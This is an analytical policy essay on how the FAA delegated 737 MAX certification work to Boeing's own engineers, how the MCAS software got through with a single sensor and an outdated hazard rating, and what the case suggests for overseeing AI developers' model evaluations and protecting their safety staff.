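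An FAA group called an Organization Management Team supervises each unit and includes specialists from every technical field the unit covers. The team that supervises Boeing's unit comes mainly from a Seattle-area FAA office that exists to oversee the company. The teams used to carry out a detailed audit every two years under *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures, Including Change 3* (2013), an order the FAA cancelled in March 2026.

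The new order replaces the audit with checks throughout the year, as the FAA explains in its *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025). A team now divides a company's system into eight elements, including training, records and corrective action, and concentrates on those with the most risk. It completes the required checks over one to four years, depending on the company's performance and the complexity of its authorisation. The FAA rates the risk of each delegated function by multiplying severity by likelihood, which it judges from the number of corrective actions the company has not yet completed. This measure of likelihood is practical, but it can reflect only problems already found.

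### What the 96 percent figure counts

The FAA chooses its level of involvement in each project based on how dangerous noncompliance would be, how novel the feature is, and how much it trusts the company and its designees. For the 737 MAX, it initially kept 58 of 93 detailed certification plans (62 percent) and 67 of 129 flight-test plans, then delegated more as the project went on. According to the Special Committee, this is typical of large projects because FAA staff grow more comfortable with the design. The number of plans the FAA keeps can therefore be quite different at the end of a project than in its first year.

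Articles about the crashes often repeat that Boeing certified 96 percent of its own work. The figure comes from a July 2019 *New York Times* investigation, which attributed it to an FAA official and gave it as the figure for 2018. The FAA issued the MAX 8's type certificate in March 2017, so the figure does not describe that project. The article also referred to Boeing's work in general, without specifying what was counted.

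If the official was counting individual findings, the figure could be accurate and still show little about who judged the hardest questions. If a project had 1,000 findings and the FAA kept 40, the company's unit would make 96 percent of the findings whether those 40 were the most dangerous or the most trivial. The 2013 government figure of over 90 percent has the same weakness.

The FAA's guide with the trade associations quotes a figure of nearly 100 percent for the agency's involvement in individual compliance activities, "either directly or through their designees". This seems to contradict the earlier percentage, but they can both be right, because the guide's figure includes Boeing engineers with delegated authority as part of the FAA, while the earlier one treats them as Boeing. Neither percentage includes the type certificate itself, which Boeing cannot issue.

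### Why delegation grew

Delegation in American aviation began in 1927, when the Commerce Department appointed doctors to examine airmen. After Congress allowed private help with certification in a 1938 law, the government appointed the first designated engineers and manufacturing inspectors. Boeing used designated engineers on its 707 in the 1950s, and the first delegated organisation for aircraft manufacture followed in 1956. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 gave the FAA power to delegate a wide range of tasks.

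Congress reconsidered delegation in 1973, but the system stayed as it was. Representative Jack Brooks complained that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves". The FAA's administrator answered that the agency needed the private sector's technical skills. The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, said the problems the board had seen generally came from how the FAA implemented delegation, not from the concept.

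The ODA rule of 2005, which the FAA issued at Congress's direction, reduced the agency's direct oversight of individual engineers. An FAA adviser oversees each designated engineer, but under the ODA system the company selected its unit members and the FAA focused on supervising the organisation. When Boeing switched in 2009, the article *FAA Grants Boeing More Autonomy On Certification* on the aviation news site AVweb described the change as more authority to "self-certify", an early example of the loose usage that the FAA now rejects. Congress passed acts in 2012 and 2018 directing the agency to delegate more, and the second called for "full utilization" of delegation. Manufacturers also wanted more delegation. AVweb reports that a Boeing vice-president thanked the FAA at a House hearing for increasing it, and that an executive from Textron Aviation asked for more.

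The joint guide envisions going further. Once the FAA has judged a company competent, it would accept the company's compliance data without a review by FAA staff or a designee. The FAA would still issue the type certificate, but nobody with government authority would judge the individual item, so the idea is closer to self-certification than to delegation.

The main practical reason for delegating is that the FAA has too few employees to do the work itself. In January 2020 it had about 7,500 designees and about 1,340 employees in its certification service, more than five designees for each employee. Boeing's unit alone had 1,399 members, more than the FAA had to oversee the whole industry. Between 2013 and 2017, the service issued 10,340 parts approvals, 4,173 supplemental type certificates (which approve modifications to existing designs), and 1,809 directives to correct unsafe conditions.

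Supporters also cite designees' knowledge and the speed of approval. FAA engineers often come from industry but can lose touch with the latest technology, while designees work with it every day. The Special Committee argues that without designees, new designs would wait in a backlog, including designs that improve safety. These are good reasons to use company engineers, but an agency that delegates because its staff know less than the designees will have trouble spotting a designee's mistake.

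Europe divides the work similarly, but under a different legal arrangement. A company that designs airliners normally needs a design organisation approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. To get one, it must have a reliable system for checking its own designs, in which an engineer who did not prepare the evidence of compliance verifies it. The agency chooses which evidence to examine and issues the type certificate, but the company may approve minor changes itself. The company's engineers sign on its behalf, so they avoid the awkward double role of an ODA unit member, but the regulator has no formal representative inside the company.

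### The defence after the crashes

The Special Committee reported in January 2020, while the 737 MAX was still grounded. It called delegation "an appropriate and effective tool" and warned that dismantling the system could make flying less safe. It also rejected the label "self-certification", arguing that delegation under strict oversight lets more experts check an aircraft and frees FAA staff for the most critical questions. The committee responded to the charge of a conflict of interest by pointing out that companies must shield their units from schedule and budget pressure, and that unit members can report problems anonymously.

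The committee conceded that commercial priorities could still conflict with safety, and that overseeing an organisation required different skills from overseeing a person. It also acknowledged that the FAA needed to clarify when its specialists and unit members should talk directly about technical concerns, and that the agency's funding might be too low.

The committee's task was to review a process and "not find fault", and much of its evidence came from briefings by the FAA, Boeing and other companies that use delegation. It also relied on the American safety record, in which deaths fell from 80.9 per 100 million airline passengers in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in 2019. Both MAX crashes happened in the 2019 fiscal year and killed 346 people, but foreign airlines were flying the aircraft, so the American rate excludes those deaths. For the roughly one billion passengers who fly in the United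 States each year, 346 deaths would be a rate of about 35 per 100 million. The low American rate is good evidence that American airlines fly safely, but much weaker evidence of how well the FAA and its designees approve designs used worldwide.

Almond, a lawyer who has advised governments on aviation oversight, had reached a harsher judgement the year before. *After the Max* draws on earlier investigations to argue that the FAA's supervision of designees during the MAX's certification fell short of American obligations under international law. Almond nevertheless proposes to repair delegation through more control over the people companies appoint, better staffing and training for the FAA engineers who oversee them, and tougher enforcement. Almond and the committee therefore disagree mainly about how well the FAA supervised its designees.

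### What an AI regulator would need first

An AI agency would need the legal power to refuse a release, and written rules that a delegate could apply without making policy. An FAA designee decides whether a design meets a requirement set by the FAA, using a method the FAA accepts. Much of the evaluation of frontier models would currently fall into categories the FAA keeps for itself, such as novel features, unproven technology and new methods of showing compliance. If an AI agency followed the aviation pattern, its own staff would have to make most of the difficult judgments at first. It could delegate particular tests once it had settled how to run them and what result to require.

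A small agency can use delegation to cover a large industry only if it has enough experts to decide which work to keep and to check the work it delegates. Even the FAA fell short of this on the 737 MAX. The much smaller federal centre that tests AI models could perhaps authorise company employees to act for it, but it would struggle to tell whether their findings were right.

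## How the 737 MAX was certified

The FAA approved the design of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 on 8 March 2017. By March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed, one flown by Lion Air and the other by Ethiopian Airlines. In both crashes, a false sensor reading caused flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover.

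Several official inquiries have reconstructed how MCAS got through certification. The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after collecting an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The report is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA, but it quotes Boeing's internal emails at length, so a reader can often check its conclusions against the evidence.

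### Bigger engines and a promise about training

In 2011 Boeing was losing business to a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. It believed it had no time to design a new aeroplane, so it put larger engines on the existing 737. The old engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing had to mount the new ones further forward and higher up.

The move changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If a pilot added thrust with the nose already high, the nose tended to rise further, which could lead to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. In a steep test manoeuvre called a wind-up turn, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, but the FAA requires a smooth feel. Boeing tried attaching small metal vanes to the wings, which did not solve the problem, and then turned to software, MCAS. When MCAS detected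 a high angle of attack, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable part of the tail, to bring the nose down.

Boeing also wanted airlines' 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. The FAA grades the training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft from Level A, which can consist of reading a bulletin, to Level E, which requires a full simulator or a real aircraft. Boeing aimed for Level B at most, which lectures or computer lessons can satisfy. In December 2011, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

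Michael Teal, the project's chief engineer, told the House committee's staff that Level B training was a "design objective". The goal affected the design. In 2013 managers rejected a computer-based backup for the airspeed readings, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. The same year, Teal listed a change connected with MCAS among the risks to Level B. The goal gave people at Boeing a financial reason to describe MCAS as a minor change, although airlines have good reasons to want aircraft their pilots already know how to fly.

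### Ten seconds in a simulator

In November 2012 two Boeing test pilots used a simulator to practise responding to a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which the stabiliser on the tail moves without a command from the pilots. One pilot, working with a colleague, recognised the fault and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to switch off power to the stabiliser, and found the result "catastrophic" because the aircraft had gained too much speed.

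An engineer then asked the two pilots how Boeing should rate the failure. Boeing could rate it hazardous, assuming that pilots who knew about MCAS would respond quickly, or it could assume that some would not and "step up to catastrophic". Boeing chose hazardous for the manoeuvre it had tested, provided that pilots were trained to recognise a runaway and worked as a team.

Because the rules do not allow a single failure to be catastrophic, the higher rating would have required Boeing to give MCAS a second source of data or limit what the software could do. The rating Boeing chose allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor.

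FAA guidance assumes that pilots will recognise a runaway stabiliser and deal with it within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found no studies to support the guidance. The FAA had commissioned this review from a team that included its own staff, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities.

Boeing had a test result that conflicted with an official assumption, and it recorded the result in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. At least four members of Boeing's delegated unit prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of these documents. The House committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA about the result, and no rule required Boeing to do so. Two pilots are too few to show how often airline crews would react slowly, but an FAA specialist who had seen both reaction times would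 have had reason to ask for a larger test.

### An addition to speed trim

In May 2013 Boeing employees discussed what to call the new software and decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company. They would describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing 737 system that also moved the stabiliser automatically. One complaint, recorded in Boeing's compliance database, was that every new "buzzword" cost the company and the airlines money in revised manuals and training. The employees also warned in their notes that emphasising a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A member of the delegated unit agreed to the plan.

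Boeing has since pointed out that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and sometimes described it as new. The House committee accepts this, and also that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. But describing it as part of that system was misleading in practice, because Boeing had never put MCAS on a commercial aircraft and it moved the stabiliser faster than speed trim did.

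Boeing also dropped a proposed cockpit light that would have warned pilots when MCAS was not working, and used the existing speed trim warning instead. The light probably would not have come on in either crash, because MCAS activated when it should not have. But every MAX pilot would have learned from it that the system existed.

### One sensor and a stronger push

Each 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight. Boeing had been more cautious with an earlier version of MCAS on an Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, had limited power and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. The pilot could override it by pulling back on the controls.

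Angle-of-attack sensors are exposed to birds and ground equipment. CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer in the delegated unit asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" or whether the software made some check, but Boeing kept MCAS reliant on a single sensor.

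Flight tests then showed that the MAX handled poorly when it was close to stalling at low speed. On 30 March 2016 Teal and the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, approved a stronger MCAS. The original version worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. The new version also worked at low speeds and could move it by up to 2.5 degrees.

MCAS could also activate again if the sensor kept reading a high angle. Two full activations of the new version would move the stabiliser by 5 degrees. When Indonesian investigators later tried two activations in a simulator with no pilot response, the control column became too heavy to move.

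According to the House committee, Boeing did not re-evaluate MCAS or analyse its possible failures again after the redesign made it stronger. Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved the change, he did not know that MCAS depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the engineers' advice, although none of them reported directly to him.

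Another opportunity to reconsider the design came in June 2016, when MCAS worked against a test pilot who was trying to adjust the stabiliser. An engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack data was faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. He was told it was not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning the tail would be far out of position. This is roughly what happened in both crashes. Participants in a meeting on 22 June concluded that a sensor failure did not justify a redesign and that the small changes they had agreed on needed no more flight tests.

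Boeing later said that its experts had considered repeated activation and expected crews to manage it with familiar techniques. In a presentation to the FAA after the first crash, Boeing said the experts had judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single one, but acknowledged that their reasons were in an email and not in the formal certification records. A new failure analysis would have required someone to set out those reasons and test them against the new limit of 2.5 degrees.

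### What the FAA saw

Some FAA staff knew about the redesign. Boeing's plan for the new software included simulator sessions and flights with FAA pilots in June and July 2016, and Boeing says FAA staff saw the stronger version during certification tests. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), an internal watchdog, found that this information had not spread through the agency. Its timeline of the certification made no recommendations (DOT OIG, 2020). Courthouse News reported that FAA employees involved in flight tests knew about the change, but certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told investigators they did not.

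The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or a preliminary safety assessment to describe the use of MCAS at low speeds. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) summarises the inspector general's finding that Boeing failed to submit certification documents covering the changes to MCAS, including its much greater power to lower the nose. An FAA engineer who relied on the documents would have assessed the earlier, weaker system.

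FAA engineers had little reason to examine MCAS more closely. Early briefings had presented it as a modification that would operate only in limited conditions, and the agency focused on features it considered riskier, such as the larger engines and the landing gear changes, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 issue papers on the MAX, but none specifically about MCAS.

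The FAA had at first kept the approval of two safety assessments that covered MCAS, one for the stabiliser and one for the automatic flight controls. Boeing submitted a revised stabiliser assessment in November 2016. The FAA accepted the submission in December and delegated the approval to Boeing's unit. In January 2017 it rejected a version of the flight controls assessment because some information needed correcting, and at the same time let Boeing's unit approve the corrected version. The aircraft received its certificate two months later.

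By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of 91 certification plans, or 87 percent. Delegating the two assessments probably removed the last point at which FAA engineers would have had to examine them. But the agency had kept the right to approve both for more than eight months after the redesign, and the engineers responsible for certification still did not know about the change.

### Out of the pilots' manual

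A few hours after Teal and Leverkuhn approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, emailed an FAA official in Seattle asking to remove MCAS from the crew operating manual and training material. Boeing argued that the software operated far outside normal flight. The official agreed without knowing about the stronger version. The House committee could not determine whether Forkner knew about it.

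FAA staff themselves approved Boeing's request to leave MCAS out, so delegation cannot explain the decision. The official needed to know only the new speed range to see that Boeing's reason for the request was weaker than before. Someone at the FAA or Boeing could also have compared the request with the hazard rating, which depended on pilots recognising a runaway and responding quickly.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, defended leaving MCAS out of the manuals by saying that the company wanted to give pilots the information they needed to fly the aircraft, without unnecessary detail about its systems. Manuals do have to leave some things out, but Indonesian investigators concluded that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for the slower speed trim system. Boeing has since agreed to put more information in its manuals.

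### The two accidents

The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor with a refurbished one. MCAS activated on the next flight, but a third pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the switches that cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches.

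The next crew therefore did not know how the previous crew had dealt with the problem. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and all 189 people on board died. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft had no known technical problems until its left sensor began giving false readings shortly after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and 157 people died.

In both accidents, the sensor that triggered MCAS also set off other warnings. Boeing had expected a false MCAS activation to look like an ordinary runaway stabiliser, which pilots train to handle. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to MCAS and the other warnings together. The board compared the two fatal flights with the earlier Lion Air flight and found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

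### The fraud case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed to defer the prosecution in return for more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. In the agreement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets pilot training requirements. The pilots had learned in about November 2016 that MCAS now worked at low speeds but did not tell the group. In January 2017 one of them, Forkner, asked the FAA to remove mention of MCAS from another training document.

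A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022. In 2024, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The government then made a new agreement with Boeing and asked the court to drop the charge. The judge granted the request in November 2025 because he felt obliged to, although he disagreed with it, according to the Spanish blogger Wicho (2025) in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*.

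In July 2026 an appeals court reversed a ruling that had let investors sue as a group over Boeing's alleged concealment of safety problems (Law360, *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*). The appeal concerned whether the investors met the standard for a group case, so it did not settle whether Boeing had concealed anything. In August a federal jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

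The criminal case supports a fairly narrow claim of fraud. Boeing made its admission in a settlement that spared it a trial, and the one employee who stood trial was acquitted. The admission concerns pilot training and does not establish that Boeing deceived the engineers who assessed the flight controls.

### Would FAA reviewers have caught it?

The House committee concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing, and the two safety assessments are good evidence for this. But if the FAA had kept approval of those assessments and changed nothing else, it would probably have approved the same design, because its engineers also needed current information and time to study it. Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts* reports that the FAA assigned too few specialists to the MAX. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in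 Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the agency's "limited involvement" and poor awareness of MCAS left it unable to judge Boeing's plans for certifying the system.

A better-informed FAA might well have stopped MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood the system, they would probably have required an issue paper, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots move with the control column. This judgement is hypothetical, but it comes from a team that spent two weeks examining the certification documents.

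The strongest evidence that Boeing concealed information is the simulator result and the 2013 plan for describing MCAS. Boeing also learned in August 2017 that a separate alert, meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, did not work on most MAX aircraft. It planned to fix the alert in 2020 and kept delivering the aircraft without telling the FAA or its customers. Direct FAA review would have made concealment harder, because reviewers can ask for test results that a company has not volunteered, though they have to know enough to ask.

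Boeing could leave much of this out without breaking a rule. An unfinished FAA review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in what Boeing had provided about MCAS, but no failure to comply with regulations. DOT OIG similarly concluded in February 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. Two senior Republicans on the House committee, Sam Graves and Garret Graves, emphasised in a statement published by AJOT that the FAA had followed its process, and said that the assumptions behind its decisions needed to be re-evaluated. The Democratic staff thought that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the process was flawed. The two sides disagree more about how much of the system to change than about the facts.

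The assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds is the hardest problem to blame on delegation, because it came from the FAA's own guidance. An FAA engineer applying that guidance would have assumed the same thing Boeing did. Federal rules required the analysis to consider the warnings a crew would receive, so a determined reviewer could have asked Boeing to simulate them all together. But reliably preventing the mistake would have required better evidence about how pilots react. Even after the crashes, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

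Keeping more certification work in-house would not have fixed the FAA's fragmented review. Its flight-test staff knew about the stronger MCAS, but its engineers and training specialists did not. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) quotes the joint review's finding that MCAS was never evaluated in the certification documents as "a complete and integrated function". The FAA needed someone to follow the system across departments, or at least a rule that a change reported to one group must reach the others.

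Pilots and mechanics made mistakes too. The Lion Air captain's log entry was incomplete, and the mechanic's photographs of the sensor repair showed a different aircraft. The FAA later closed the Florida company that had refurbished the sensor. Lion Air had a poor safety record, but both pilots on its fatal flight had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, and Ethiopian Airlines had a better reputation. The FAA could not have prevented a bad repair or an incomplete log by reviewing the design, but it could have required a design in which one faulty sensor did not leave an overloaded crew with a few seconds to save the aircraft.

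### A rating that nobody reopened

The failure to revisit MCAS's hazard rating was probably the most damaging decision in the certification. Boeing first assessed MCAS when it could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at high speed. It then made the system more than four times as powerful and extended it to low speeds, but kept an assumption about how pilots would respond that one of Boeing's own pilots had already failed to meet. The old rating continued to justify the single sensor and gave the FAA little reason to pay attention to the system.

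AI developers face a similar problem when a model becomes more capable after they have assessed its risks, for example because they give it new tools or more freedom to act. Anthropic's separate analyses of significantly more capable models partly address this, but Anthropic decides what counts as significant. The threshold is harder to set than it would have been for MCAS, whose power Boeing could measure in degrees. A developer could still specify in advance which changes require a new assessment, and send the new results to everyone who relied on the old ones.

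## Company employees who certify on the regulator's behalf

The unit members who handled Boeing's record of the slow simulator reaction acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and decided on their promotions. An engineer in that position who rejects a colleague's analysis may delay a programme worth billions of dollars, and then has to keep working for the managers who wanted it approved.

### What Boeing's unit members reported

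In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX 8, Boeing surveyed its unit members about undue pressure on their work. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Transportation Committee. Of the more than 520 people who answered, 39 percent, or about 200, believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80 percent of that group had noticed it in more than one situation. DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the committee and its aviation subcommittee, wrote to other members of Congress that 29 percent of respondents were concerned about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

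The survey asked about perceived and "potential" pressure, which could range from a threat to a manager asking too often when a report would be ready. In their comments, respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the "dual role" of unit members who also served as Boeing's technical experts. The figures do not show how many people approved something they should have rejected. The respondents may also have been unrepresentative. The unit had 1,399 members in January 2020, and if it was about that size in 2016, more than half did not respond. But even if none of those members felt pressure, about one in seven of the whole unit did.

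Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress in 2019 that 97 percent of survey respondents understood how to report undue pressure. That reflects well on Boeing's training, but people who know the procedure may still be afraid to use it. Boeing's chief engineer for commercial aircraft said at the same hearing that the company trained managers in how to treat unit members, and that the FAA had audited and agreed with its follow-up measures.

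Boeing removed one FAA-authorised engineer from the MAX programme, according to HeraldNet's *Boeing pressured FAA-authorized engineers on safety issues* (2019). A former unit member who described the removal said people in that role had "nobody supporting them". John Goglia, a former member of the National Transportation Safety Board, warned that removing someone for being strict about safety rules would discourage others. A company may therefore be able to influence a large unit by punishing very few people.

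Unit members had also lost much of their contact with the agency they represented. Before the ODA system, companies proposed engineers as designees, and FAA engineers assessed their competence and ethics during a training period. Dostert describes this arrangement from an FAA engineer's perspective in *Aircraft Certification Service Considerations for Addressing Shortfalls*. Designees could call the FAA's specialists directly, but under the ODA system, he writes, Boeing required unit members to get permission first. General Electric's ODA manager told FAA staff that the agency had discouraged such calls because its local office had nobody free to answer them. Dostert argues for a return to the old system and relies on unnamed sources for some claims, but HeraldNet also reported that the FAA had stopped dealing directly with these engineers.

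### FAA managers who overruled their staff

A unit member who did reach the FAA could not count on its managers for support. In 2012, after receiving anonymous faxes, the Transportation Department's inspector general interviewed FAA employees who oversaw the design of large aeroplanes. *Boeing had too much sway vetting its own planes, FAA was warned* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that an investigator confirmed that FAA managers had not always supported employees' efforts to "hold Boeing accountable". Managers had overturned a staff recommendation to remove the administrator Boeing had chosen to run its unit. Many employees said they had faced retaliation for speaking up.

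This was three years after Boeing's unit began work and well before the decisions about MCAS. The problem apparently persisted. According to Dostert, about a dozen FAA engineers and managers shared concerns about the MAX's rudder cables, and the agency never addressed them. He thinks this was partly because the FAA rewarded managers for meeting industry schedules. *FAA Oversight Employees Pressured by Manufacturers* describes a private company's report on the FAA's safety culture, in which an employee said the message to staff was "Don't rock the boat" with Boeing.

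Some experienced officials thought better of delegation. Steve Wallace, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, told the Los Angeles Times that it worked extremely well for the most part and that the people in it had great integrity. He may be right about most of them, but a regulator has to plan for disagreements between honest engineers and managers. The 2012 findings suggest that FAA managers sided with the company in some of these disagreements.

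### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, kept delegation but gave unit members more protection. Since January 2022, companies that design aircraft have needed the FAA's approval for each new unit member. This restored a check that the agency had given up when it introduced the ODA system.

The law also forbids both the company and the FAA to stop unit members from communicating with FAA staff, which addresses the restrictions Dostert described at Boeing and General Electric. A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a unit member's delegated work can now face a civil penalty. Interference includes threats and harassment. It also includes giving a unit member duties that conflict with the delegated ones, which covers the "dual role" that respondents complained about in 2016.

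Congress also limited what the FAA could delegate. If the failure of a design feature could be hazardous or catastrophic, the agency must review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on that feature or the review of its safety assessment. The rule covers novel features that meet this description but exempts routine tasks. It would probably have applied to MCAS, whose failure Boeing rated hazardous in the manoeuvre it tested. Before delegating approval of the stabiliser assessment, FAA specialists would have had to examine the assumption that pilots react within four seconds. However, the rule depends on the hazard rating that the manufacturer proposes.

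### Whether the reforms worked

The early evidence was discouraging, but it is not a fair test of the Act because the FAA had not yet begun approving new unit members. DOT OIG concluded in February 2021 that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure its members were independent enough. That August, Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that the FAA had identified new concerns about the unit, similar to those investigators had raised after the crashes.

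In spring 2022 Boeing paid for another survey, which the Harvard Business School professor Eugene Soltes designed and ran. He sent it to just over 1,000 engineers in the unit, and 71 percent responded, The Spokesman-Review reported. About 24 percent feared retaliation for speaking out. In 2016, 29 percent had worried about reporting pressure. Soltes said that around 20 percent of employees at a large multinational typically report such fear. But most of those employees do not make safety findings for a government, so an ordinary level of fear is a low standard for this group.

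The Act also required a panel of experts to review Boeing. The panel began work in March 2023 and finished in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and a review of over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, credits Boeing with separating the unit's management from the company's design engineers and business units in 2021 and appointing an ombudsperson for unit members in 2022. The panel thought the restructuring had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation.

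After Boeing's reforms, managers could still punish a member of the certification unit through pay or through the rankings that decide who loses work in a downturn. Some members said that their leaders had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns. Some engineers rarely dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, so the separation was incomplete in practice. The supervisors who decided a unit member's pay also took part in the yearly audit of that person's delegated work. When the panel asked for measurements showing whether the reforms were working, Boeing had none.

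FAA employees told the FAA panel that their managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's oversight team and the unit members, without consulting either. The inspector general had found something similar 12 years earlier. The panel also heard that FAA staff had put pressure on unit members by asking them for information outside their delegated duties, for instance about suppliers and production quality. A regulator can learn a lot from an employee inside a factory, but colleagues who think a unit member is informing on them may stop sharing information the member needs.

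The panel relied mainly on interviews, so its report is better evidence that these things happened than of how often they did. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### The door plug and the renewal

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was still working, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland. The pilots landed safely, and nobody was seriously injured. FLYING's *DOT Audit* says the plug had been improperly installed, so the accident is better evidence about work in Boeing's factory than about how unit members judge designs.

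The accident also shows that moving certification work from a company to its regulator does not guarantee that defects will be caught. The FAA's own inspectors were issuing the MAX's airworthiness certificates when Boeing built this aircraft, and they did not catch the faulty installation. In October 2024 the inspector general judged that the FAA's efforts to resolve production problems at Boeing and deal with allegations of undue pressure were "not effective", according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024). One reason was that the agency did not use data to decide where to direct its audits.

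In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. The renewal is weak evidence that the ODA unit had become independent, because the FAA could not have replaced the unit's members with its own staff without halting much of Boeing's work. In practice, the FAA can take back only particular tasks, as it did with issuing airworthiness certificates.

### What the alternate weeks could test

On 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA began a trial in which they issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. The trial ended on 20 July 2026, when Boeing took the task back in full. The FAA (2025) said the arrangement would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. During assembly, inspectors can see parts that are hidden in the finished aircraft.

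This experiment gave better evidence about delegation than most, because much more lenient inspectors should have reported fewer problems in their weeks. But the FAA announced only that the findings were "comparable" and gave no figures for aircraft inspected or faults found. Eight months also gave each side only about 17 weeks, which is enough to compare common faults but not rare ones. If one aircraft in 500 had a dangerous hidden defect and each side certified 150 aircraft, there would be a better than even chance that neither side encountered the defect. The findings would also match if inspectors on both sides missed the same faults.

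The trial could not test how well unit members judge new designs, because the certificates cover only whether an aircraft matches its approved design. If the FAA and Boeing had alternated weeks in 2018, both would have correctly passed aircraft with the single-sensor MCAS. To test design work, FAA engineers and unit members could assess the same safety analysis separately and compare their conclusions. That would take up the specialists' time that delegation is meant to save, so the FAA could do it only for a sample, ideally one that included novel features.

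### Safety staff at AI companies

The employees who test an AI model and write its risk assessment work only for the developer and have no duty to a regulator. They therefore avoid the conflict that unit members face, but they also lack a unit member's authority. If the FAA delegates a finding to Boeing's unit and the unit's members refuse to make it, the design cannot proceed until they or the FAA are satisfied. An AI developer's leaders can legally release a model over the objections of their safety staff. No American law makes it an offence for a manager to pressure an evaluator.

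California's SB 53 protects some of these employees, namely those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting, or bar them by contract from reporting, a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or the employee's own superiors. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

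Boeing's experience suggests that the updates are worthwhile, because the FAA panel found that Boeing employees often did not learn what had happened to their reports. The panel also found that many employees distrusted the anonymity of the company's reporting system. Anonymity may be even harder to protect at an AI company, where perhaps only a handful of people know about a given test result. The law gives no agency the power to hold a release while investigating an evaluator's warning.

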